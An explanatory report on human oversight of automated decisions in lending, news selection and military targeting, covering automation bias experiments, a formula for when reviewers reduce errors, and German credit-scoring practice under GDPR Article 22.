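# Human oversight of automated decisions in lending, news selection and military targeting

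## How decisions are delegated to machines and how people oversee them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions that people used to make themselves, such as who gets credit, which story leads a news homepage, and which building an air force attacks. The software may be a machine-learning model or a simple table of points. A person usually remains in the process to approve, correct or answer for the results, and many laws rely on that person as a safeguard.

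Delegation means letting a system's output determine, or largely determine, a decision a person used to make. A decision-support system scores, ranks or recommends, while a person formally decides. The two can overlap, because a loan officer who always follows the system's recommendation has in practice delegated the decision.

### From data to effect

*Scoring and Modeling* (FDIC, 2007), a chapter of the manual that Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation examiners use to inspect US banks, describes how credit card lenders score applications. The bank's software adds up points for items on the form, such as income, years in the current job and whether the applicant rents or owns a home. The bank then compares the total with a threshold, which it sets according to how much risk it wants to take. More complex lenders often use two scores, one from the form and one from a credit bureau, a company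 that collects repayment records. An applicant who clears both thresholds gets the card, and one who misses both does not. For applicants who clear only one, the bank has to work out from past losses which combinations of scores are worth accepting.

An employee may still override the system's recommendation. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management, distinguishes a high-side override, in which the employee refuses an applicant the system would accept, from a low-side override, in which the employee accepts an applicant the system would refuse.

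The New York Times publishes more than 250 stories a day but has room for only 50 to 60 on its homepage at a time, according to one of its data scientists in Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024). A recommender system, software that selects and orders items for each user, helps choose the stories for parts of the page. Editors pick the pool of eligible stories by hand or define it by rules. The system ranks the pool, often with a method that favours stories readers find engaging and can adjust to one reader's history or location. It then applies the newsroom's rules, and an editor can pin a story to the top regardless of the ranking. The number of slots acts as the threshold, so a story that ranks one place too low does not appear in that part of the page.

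Armed forces disclose much less about their methods, so targeting can only be described in outline. Software searches surveillance data, such as aerial images or phone records, for patterns that its designers link to enemy activity. If a building matches strongly enough, it becomes a candidate for target nomination, which means proposing a person, building or object for attack, subject to a commander's approval. Analysts may check the match against other intelligence. Before approving a strike, the commander has to judge whether the building is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

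### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" if they must act before each decision takes effect, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. When a bank's software approves a card in seconds with no employee involved, people are "out of the loop", although someone at the bank chose the cut-off for approval.

These labels don't show how much the person can change. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify arrangements using computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. They model the software as a machine that can pause to query a human. In "trivial monitoring", the human's answer cannot alter the range of possible results and the person can only halt the process, as when a driver accepts or rejects a single route from a route planner. In "endpoint action", the machine makes one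 query that matters, at the very end, and outputs the answer, as when the driver picks from several routes. In "involved interaction", the machine may make any number of queries along the way, as when the driver works through the whole trip with the software, including fuel stops.

By this measure, a commander who can only approve or cancel a proposed strike is a monitor, even though the strike requires the commander's approval. That power can still save lives, and Chiodo and colleagues count it as a crucial safety role. They see more promise in involved interaction, but the more often human and machine exchange inputs, the harder it becomes to say who is responsible for the result. The mathematics also doesn't account for human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions can be mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (over a million) options, but a person can only manage the questions.

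### Before, during and after

Choices that people make before a system goes into use affect every case it later handles. People set the objective, such as whether a homepage algorithm pursues engagement alone or weighs it against the importance that editors assign. They also choose the data, and flaws in the data carry over into the score. The FDIC explains that when a bank does not report a customer's credit limit to the bureau, the scoring model may substitute the customer's highest past balance. The customer then appears to be using more of the available credit than they are, and their score can fall because of the bank's reporting habits. A loan officer who sees only the final score would probably never notice the error.

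Setting the threshold means choosing which mistakes to accept. A lower threshold admits more borrowers who will repay but also more who will default, and in target nomination it brings in more genuine military sites but also more homes. The threshold also affects the reviewers' workload. If nominations double and the staff stays the same size, reviewers have half as much time for each one.

Organisations can limit what a system is used for and test it before they use it. FDIC examiners expect a bank to use each model only for its intended purpose, or to retest it for any new purpose, and to compare its predictions with actual results regularly. Tests can also look for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not the harm was intended.

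While the system runs, people can approve its outputs, override them or stop it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats this as the stage where oversight can matter most, because a person can still prevent the harm. That seems right for a single case, but an override helps one applicant and leaves the cut-off unchanged for the next. For important decisions, the EDPS describes a four-eyes rule, under which a second reviewer either checks the first one's decision or judges the case without seeing it, which keeps the first opinion from influencing the second.

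After an automated decision, people can give reasons for it, hear appeals, audit and investigate. A US lender that refuses credit or worsens the terms must send an adverse action notice stating the main reasons. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, interprets it as requiring human review before such a decision, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific legislation. When an exception applies, the person affected can afterwards give their view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene.

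An audit of many decisions can reveal patterns that no single appeal would. When there are too many decisions to check them all, reviewers can check a sample. The EDPS warns that sampling finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect and can miss errors concentrated in a small group.

### What the person is there to do

Policymakers tend to assume that people and machines will make up for each other's weaknesses. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this assumption a trap and trace it to a 1951 list of what each does better. Combining a person and a machine creates a new system with its own faults. The person may slow the machine down, or the machine may work too fast for the person to have time to think.

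Lawmakers also rarely specify what they want the person overseeing a system to do, and Crootof, Kaminski and Price identify nine possible roles. The most familiar is correction, in which a reviewer may catch plain errors, counteract bias, or adjust a sound general rule to an unusual case. For example, a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available, which is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A second role is resilience, in which someone takes over from the system or shuts it down when it fails.

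Several of the other roles have little to do with accuracy. A person may supply reasons that make a decision easier to accept. A person may also be included to respect the dignity of those affected, on the view that letting a machine alone decide something important about people demeans them. Human involvement can also slow decisions down when that is useful. Some people in the loop connect the system to its users, some are kept there to protect their jobs, and some serve as a token that somebody did something about the risk.

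The ninth role is accountability. It is fair to hold a person responsible for the final decision if they have the power, information and time to make it. Otherwise they may be what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who is there to absorb blame. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator takes the blame and so protects the system and the people who designed or bought it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

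The same conduct by a human overseer can succeed in one role and fail in another. An appeals officer who listens carefully but never changes an outcome may respect people's dignity without correcting any errors. Slow approval of air strikes is a defect if the commander wants speed, but it is what a regulator wants if the overseer is there to slow decisions down.

### Rubber-stamping and quasi-automation

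Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without the time, information or authority to judge them. Even a reviewer who has all three may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, reports that some experiments found excessive trust in algorithms and others found excessive suspicion, especially after people had watched an algorithm make mistakes. Short deadlines push reviewers towards acceptance. Fear of blame can do the same, since a reviewer who follows the machine can point to it when things go wrong.

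*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for a process that is effectively automatic, with a person added as a rubber stamp. Wagner offers seven criteria, all matters of degree. Quasi-automation is more likely the less time, training and support the operator has, the more liability the operator carries, and the more the operator must adapt to the system. The other two criteria are whether the operator sees all the relevant information and whether the operator has, and regularly uses, the authority to change the outcome. Wagner cites a figure from the EU's border agency that a guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, which leaves little time to question a tip from software.

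Many legal protections apply only to fully automated decisions, so an organisation may try to avoid them by adding a token human reviewer. Levitina points out that it may then also avoid telling people that software was involved. Guidance from European regulators tries to prevent such evasion by counting human involvement only where the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's highest court addressed the same problem in its 2023 ruling on the German credit-scoring company Schufa. The European Data Protection Supervisor wants organisations to presume that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to supervise the system as if it ran by itself.

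The EDPS also adopts four necessary conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues:

- The system gives operators a means to intervene and override.
- Operators have the information they need to understand and evaluate its decisions.
- Operators have agency, so that they really can override when appropriate.
- Operators have fitting intentions: they are trying to prevent harm and treat people fairly.

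The first and third conditions are not always met together, because staff can have an override button but be too afraid of punishment to press it. The EDPS therefore gives much of the responsibility to employers, who should allow enough time for review and train staff on examples of the system's failures.

Wagner's test of regular disagreement is hard to apply because a reviewer who almost never overrides the system may be inattentive, or the system may be very good. The EDPS paper describes two techniques that help distinguish these cases. An organisation can record the reviewer's own judgement before revealing the machine's. It can also insert fictional cases, as X-ray screening systems do with images of fake threats, and count how many the reviewer catches.

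### Meaningful human control

In the debate over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves once launched, the common demand is for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that such control requires both that a system respond to human reasons and that an informed person be answerable for its effects.

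The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test for tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a method tracks whether children are present at a target if it would report them if they were there and would not report them if they were absent. A good record on past cases does not show that a method meets this test. One image classifier separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

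The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Then nobody meets the condition, and there is a responsibility gap.

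Scholars disagree about when a person must exercise this control. Peter Asaro and others insist on a human decision close to the time of each attack. Roorda replies that proper planning under NATO's targeting procedures can be enough, because commanders will then send the weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that planning can be enough, but doubt that current procedures ensure that commanders understand the machines. Their account leaves open whose reasons a system should track. It also implies that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. They accept this because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

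### How lending, news and targeting differ

News selection probably involves the most automated decisions, because software can rearrange parts of a page for each reader. No editor could approve every version, so editors rely on rules and step in occasionally. Lenders also handle large numbers of applications, but they can set the doubtful ones aside for a person to review. In military targeting, people could in principle review every nominated target individually, although software can increase the number of nominations faster than an armed force can train analysts.

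A bank loses little by taking another day over a difficult application, but a military unit that delays may lose its target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that the advantage of speed may influence how much human judgement armed forces think they need. Some mistakes are also harder to repair than others. A military mistake that kills someone cannot be undone, while an editor can move a story back up within minutes. A bank can reverse a refusal, though perhaps after the applicant has lost the house they meant to buy.

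A borrower who is refused a loan learns of the refusal and often has a right to reasons or to human review. Readers of a news homepage do not find out which stories the ranking left out. Nieman Lab reports that even New York Times journalists could not tell whether their own stories were appearing in some parts of the homepage, because the software filters out articles a user has already read. People in a targeted building may get a warning to leave, but they get no account of the evidence and no hearing. An investigation may later establish what went wrong, but only the choices made before the strike and the person who approves it can prevent the mistake.

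## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct machine recommendations

A reviewer corrects some of a system's wrong outputs but also changes some of its right ones to wrong ones. Review makes decisions more accurate only when the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, and experiments since 2019 suggest that this happens less often than lawmakers assume. Most of those experiments gave students, online workers or professionals simplified tasks, so they are better evidence of how review can fail than of how often it fails in a bank or a military headquarters.

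### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. A reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong outputs and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. After review, the errors consist of the wrong outputs that the reviewer missed plus the right outputs that the reviewer reversed:

error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If a system errs in 5% of 10,000 loan applications, 500 of its outputs are wrong and 9,500 are right. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors fixes 200 decisions, but if the same reviewer wrongly overturns 3% of the right outputs, that adds 285 errors. The bank would then be paying for a review that leaves it with 585 wrong decisions, an error rate of 5.85% instead of 5%.

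Review removes *ce* from the error rate and adds *(1 − e)f*, so it helps only if

ce > (1 − e)f

Rearranged, the condition is c/f > (1 − e)/e. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. The more accurate the system, the harder this becomes:

| Machine error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to overturn a wrong output than a right one | Error after review if c = 40% and f = 3% |
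|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.85% |
| 1% | 99 | 3.57% |

A reviewer who overturns outputs at random overturns wrong and correct outputs at the same rate (*c* = *f*), so review helps only if the machine is wrong more than half the time.

The formula weights all mistakes equally, which is often unrealistic. If missing an error is *L* times as bad as overturning a correct output, the condition becomes Lce > (1 − e)f. With the rates in the loan example, review is worth having once *L* exceeds about 1.4. A commander who thinks bombing a home is far worse than cancelling a strike on a real military site should therefore keep a reviewer with these rates, even though they raise the total number of errors.

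### Bankers with fair and unfair advice

The experiment closest to lending comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, about half from banking and half from human resources. Earlier, 528 members of the public had played the applicants. In the lending task, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, which an imaginary project tripled, and chose how much to return to the lender.

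The bankers looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended on what one of their chosen applicants had returned. One group chose without help. A second group saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "fair" model that left both out.

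In the team's fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), bankers without AI picked borrowers who returned 109 units on average, about what random picks would have returned. Their picks returned 110 with the generic model and 107 with the fair model. If they had followed the recommendations, they would have received 120 and 115, respectively. Across both professions, when the AI rated one applicant much higher, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

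The gap between the bankers and the models is probably exaggerated, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 applicants and kept no separate group for testing. Still, the bankers gained nothing measurable from the advice, and that result doesn't depend on how well the models would perform on new applicants.

When they chose alone, the professionals as a whole favoured women and Germans, although the bankers among them showed neither preference. The generic AI, which graded men and Germans higher, shifted choices against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but Italians remained at a disadvantage. The professionals followed the two models equally often and rated them as equally fair, even though the researchers had told each group how its model worked and had warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

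The professionals' own leanings affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. How much people said they had relied on the AI was also unrelated to how often they had followed it, so a bank may not learn how much its reviewers follow the AI by asking them. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards and heard that staff saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

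An older experiment reached a similar result with lay people. In Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, used a risk score to help them make predictions for loans and for the release of defendants before trial. The researchers varied how they presented the score and structured the task. Some versions improved performance, but participants could not effectively judge the accuracy of the predictions in any version.

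*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews this and related work and concludes that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people typically misjudge when to depart from it. On that evidence, people predict better with a score than without one, but worse than the score alone. This is good news for a bank that is replacing its loan officers' unaided judgement, but should worry a legislator who has added a reviewer to catch the machine's mistakes.

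### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

In real operations, military crews have made mistakes with aircraft both by relying too much on automated systems and by rejecting their correct output. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of using the automated settings by default. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

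Horowitz and Kahn tested the general public on a similar task. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, pictures of aircraft and asked whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

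People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

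Participants' lack of skill at the task may also explain part of the switching. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing. People that bad at the task have good reason to take advice, especially from an adviser described as well tested. The switching rate therefore measures how much participants relied on the adviser, but it can't show by itself how much of that reliance was a mistake.

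Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Using only the trials with wrong AI advice and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the researchers estimated that cadets switched in 8.3% of trials and the comparison group in 18.2%.

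Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion, but this number is probably misleading. They describe an analysis limited to trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and the AI gave advice in 44% of those rounds, or about 519 trials. The analysis has 516 trials, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it.

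The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice looks more solid, though its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI helped, but they did not test the training. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice against the public's 52%, although adjusting for this did not remove the gap. The public had also taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Encouragingly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested (8.5%) as for one still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference among comparable members of the public.

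### Explanations, time pressure and the order of steps

In the experiments that Green collected, mostly from 2019 to 2021, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, although policymakers often hope that explanations will help reviewers catch more errors. Explanations sometimes led people to trust wrong recommendations more. In one experiment, people trusted the advice more even when the explanation had no connection to how the algorithm worked. In another, people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its errors.

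Gaudeul and colleagues gave all their AI-assisted professionals a grade for each characteristic of each applicant, as an explanation of the recommendation. They produced the grades with LIME, a technique that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction. No group saw recommendations without explanations, so the low rate of agreement doesn't show whether the grades helped, hurt or made no difference.

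The order of steps may matter more. Green considers it promising to ask people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, and the European Data Protection Supervisor also describes this technique. In both aircraft experiments, every participant identified the plane before seeing the advice. The results may therefore understate automation bias among analysts who start from a machine-generated list of targets.

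There is little evidence on time pressure, given its importance. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time limits with more heavily hidden aircraft, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of time. Seven seconds is not absurdly short for a test, since early press reports said operators in Gaza had only seconds to approve a strike, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. Neither team varied workload, and participants judged only ten aircraft or 12 pairs of applicants, too few to measure what happens to a reviewer's attention after several hundred cases.

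Newer work on lending concentrates on the rules for overriding a model. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview about a study of loan decisions, the researchers say that performance improves when institutions carefully design how staff work with the model instead of leaving it informal. They recommend highlighting signs that the model may not fit a case and specifying when and how staff should override it. They also want lenders to track how each type of error changes, because overall accuracy can stay the same while staff reject more good borrowers and accept fewer bad ones.

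### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all of them rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people do badly. Outside the laboratory, for example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

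His second argument, a political one, is that requiring human review makes a poor system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the technology companies blamed the human operators. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, even though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

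The review formula supports Green here in a way he does not mention. With an error rate of 96%, almost any reviewer improves on the machine. One who caught 90% of the errors and wrongly rejected 3% of the right matches would greatly reduce the error rate, but just under 10% of results would still be wrong. A reviewer does better than the machine alone when ce > (1 − e)f, and this condition is easiest to meet when the machine's error rate is very high. The condition does not show whether anyone should use the machine at all, and a requirement for human review can make it easy to skip that question.

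Green finds the same evasion in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the score's errors. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it may never change a sentence, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some. In his view, the court used judicial discretion to avoid asking whether COMPAS was good enough for that purpose.

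He proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than having governments let algorithms decide alone. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It would then publish this justification, which the public would have to review and approve before the agency could use the algorithm. The demand for evidence goes back to Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019), which called for rigorous evaluation of risk scores by their real-world effects.

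The first stage seems right, and a bank or an army could adopt it as easily as a welfare agency. It puts the burden of proof on the institution that chose the system and has the data. The second stage is harder to extend. A bank's customers don't vote on its credit model, and an air force won't publish how it selects targets, although a regulator or a parliamentary committee could examine the evidence in private. Requiring proof before use is also difficult in practice, because convincing evidence about trained staff has to come from trained staff using the system, so an agency would need permission for a limited trial first.

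Green's argument is also stronger against using human review as a substitute for a good system than against human review in general, which may serve purposes other than accuracy. He leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. He lists training, written reasons for overrides and a supervisor's approval as measures worth testing, though he doubts that they would fully solve the problem.

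### Reviewers who know something the model doesn't

Green's survey includes one clear exception to his rule. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a tool that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. An evaluation found that the screeners overrode many of the tool's errors. One plausible reason is that screeners can consider details of a report that the tool doesn't use.

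In the laboratory experiments, reviewers mostly have no information that the model lacks. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their models no information that the bankers lacked, and the bankers had none that the generic model lacked. Under those conditions, a person can beat the model only by making better use of the same six facts, which is what statistical models are good at. A loan officer who knows that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave, or an analyst with a recent report that families have moved into a building, may have something that is missing from the model's data. The bankers in the interviews saw their value in this ability to assess an individual's situation, and they may be right even though they did poorly in the experiment.

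Extra information can also mislead reviewers. A reviewer who favors a borrower because of a firm handshake is using information that the model lacks, but would decide better without it. Extra information helps only if it raises *c* by more than enough to offset any rise in *f*. An institution can test this by recording why reviewers overrode the system and how those cases turned out.

An institution can also change the arithmetic by sending people only the cases about which the system is unsure, as some German banks do. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, considers human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. The condition for review to help keeps its form, but the relevant error rate is now the one among the referred cases, *e_u*:

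c × e_u > (1 − e_u)f

Suppose the system in the loan example refers only the 1,000 applications closest to its threshold, and it is wrong on 300 of them. The other 9,000 contain the remaining 200 errors. To reduce errors overall, the reviewer now has to be more than about 2.3 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, instead of 19 times. If the reviewer still overturns 40% of wrong outputs and 3% of right ones, they correct 120 decisions and introduce 21 new errors. Errors fall from 500 to 401, or 4.01% of all applications, and the reviewer looks at a tenth as many files.

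The assumption that *c* and *f* stay the same is optimistic, because cases that are hard for the machine may also be hard for people. If the reviewer wrongly overturned 20% of the right outputs among the referred cases, review would correct 120 decisions but make 140 others wrong, leaving the bank worse off. The break-even point for that rate is about 17%. Referral also leaves the system's 200 high-confidence errors uncorrected. The image classifier that took snow for evidence of a wolf would probably have assigned high confidence scores to its wrong answers.

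### Trained staff and real stakes

Experimenters need many instances of wrong advice to measure how people handle it, and in the aircraft experiments each suggestion was randomly right or wrong. A system in actual use may be wrong in one case in 50 or fewer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Reviewers in a bank or a targeting cell could therefore miss a larger share of errors than the cadets did, even though the reviewers have more experience.

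Other differences could help real staff. They learn over months how a system behaves, can ask a colleague and may have more than a few seconds to decide. The cadets received a small course bonus for finishing the survey, worth 0.1% of the available points, and risked nothing if they misidentified a plane. An officer who may kill the wrong people has much stronger reasons to check, although fear of blame can also discourage checking. Officers also follow procedures, and Kahn and colleagues point out that if these require too much trust in a system, bad results can follow even when no individual is biased. They suggest experiments with teams and with mid-career officers.

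*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its authors call the first real-world field experiment of its kind. A judge deciding on release before trial received risk scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases, so the judge's decisions with and without them can be compared. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that comparing the judge with the score alone is more difficult, because no defendants had their release decided by the score alone and its performance without a judge has to be inferred.

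Even a field experiment needs a way to tell which decisions were right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses this problem for the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly to protect fundamental rights. The supplier of a hiring tool may define fairness by a statistical measure, while the person overseeing the tool has to apply EU non-discrimination law, which has depended more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. Two careful reviewers could then disagree about which outputs were errors, and so get different values for *e*, *c* and *f*.

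In lending, repayment eventually shows whether a decision was right, but only if the loan was made. A bank can therefore check a loan officer's decision to accept an applicant whom the system would refuse, but not a decision to refuse one whom the system would accept, so it can't directly count the good borrowers its reviewers have turned away. An air force has the same difficulty with a strike that a commander cancels, unless later intelligence reveals what was in the targeted building.

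## Credit scoring in Germany and Austria and the right to a human decision

EU law bars lenders from letting software alone decide who gets credit, with a few exceptions. How much this protects applicants depends largely on what bank staff do with the software's recommendations, and there is little published evidence about that.

### A traffic light for loan officers

In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how German lenders decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million, above which banks involve people more heavily. The team held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit agencies, research, consumer advocacy and campaign groups, and then interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and representatives of BaFin, the German financial regulator, and of Schufa, the credit agency that German lenders usually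 consult. The researchers relied on these people's descriptions and did not count how often anyone overrode a recommendation, so their study is better evidence of how German banks organise human review than of how well the review works.

A customer applies online, at a branch or through an adviser. The bank's system rates the applicant using the bank's own data, such as income, spending and past transactions, and an external score that reflects things like missed payments, credit cards and current loans. The loan officer sees the result as a coloured light. Green means staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, and the loan officer must ask a risk analyst to review the application. The analyst can consider criteria that the system leaves out and decide largely independently of it.

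According to the managers, these systems do not use machine learning. They apply rules that management chose and IT staff programmed. Interest rates, anti-discrimination law and staff shortages can all influence which rules management chooses. Choosing the rules probably gives managers more influence over lending than any loan officer has. If managers narrow the yellow band, fewer applications reach the analyst, who then makes fewer decisions but keeps the same formal authority.

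One credit risk expert insisted that people make the decisions and that the rating is only one factor, since an analyst may approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good one. That may well be true of yellow cases, but it is harder to believe of an online application that turns red. Nobody outside the banks can check this without data on how often analysts override the rating.

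### Applicants who don't fit the form

Züger and colleagues recommend the yellow light as a model for other fields, because the system refers a case to a person when it cannot reach a reliable answer. But it can only do so when the reason for doubt shows up in its data. Application forms have fixed fields, and one banking expert complained that online forms often have no free-text box where customers could explain anything unusual.

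An adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted severance pay shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment easily covered the gap. The software counted him as having no income, and the adviser expected it to recommend refusal every time. It would presumably rate such a case red instead of yellow because nothing in the data looks doubtful, so a person has to notice that the data describe the applicant poorly.

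In another case, parents on parental leave wanted a home loan. An employee found their situation understandable, and the bank handled the whole application manually. The banker who told the story had never expected to grant a home loan that way.

Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and propose adding it to the nine roles for people in the loop that Crootof, Kaminski and Price listed. It also gives the reviewer facts that the model doesn't have, an advantage that bankers in the Joint Research Centre's lending experiment lacked.

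The same freedom can hurt applicants. An adviser to business customers saw nothing wrong with one customer, but colleagues in the credit department objected because the bank had once had a default in that customer's sector. A single default is very weak evidence about the next borrower. The adviser pointed out that a machine would have looked only at the figures, which can be an advantage or a disadvantage.

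According to a financial researcher, a representative of one lender said at a conference that it would reject a consumer loan if an employee had a bad feeling about it, even if everything looked good. A lender can't check these rejections, known as high-side overrides, against repayment because the loans are never made. An employee with poor instincts could therefore refuse good borrowers for years and still have an excellent record on the loans they approved.

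Front-desk advisers also help customers enter their details correctly. If banks move more applications online, customers will have to do this themselves and, Züger and colleagues warn, could become the last humans in the loop. The man with the severance pay might then be refused without speaking to anyone who could see what was wrong with the decision.

### Incentives inside the bank

The interviews also suggest why two employees with the same powers might use them differently. A bonus for accurate forecasts encourages caution, while a bonus for loan volume encourages risk. Fear of serious consequences for a single bad decision can also make staff less willing to override the system. Staff are also unlikely to report discrimination if the bank doesn't count it as an error.

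Many people who used the systems misunderstood them. Advisers called the software "AI", while managers explained that it followed fixed rules, and some experts directly involved in lending greatly overestimated what it could do. Someone who thinks the software has learned from millions of loans has more reason to defer to it, at least for unusual applicants, than someone who knows that a committee chose the cut-offs. Züger and colleagues recommend that banks appoint someone to oversee the whole process and explain it to everyone involved.

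These explanations are plausible, but they come from interviews. The team did not test whether changing a bonus or explaining the rules improves decisions. It recommends comparing full automation with partial human oversight, using more than default rates to judge them.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Three conditions must all hold:

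- There is a decision.
- It rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.
- It has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The exception for contracts covers only decisions necessary for a contract with the person. A law that authorises automated decisions must give people at least the same rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome as the contract and consent exceptions do. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

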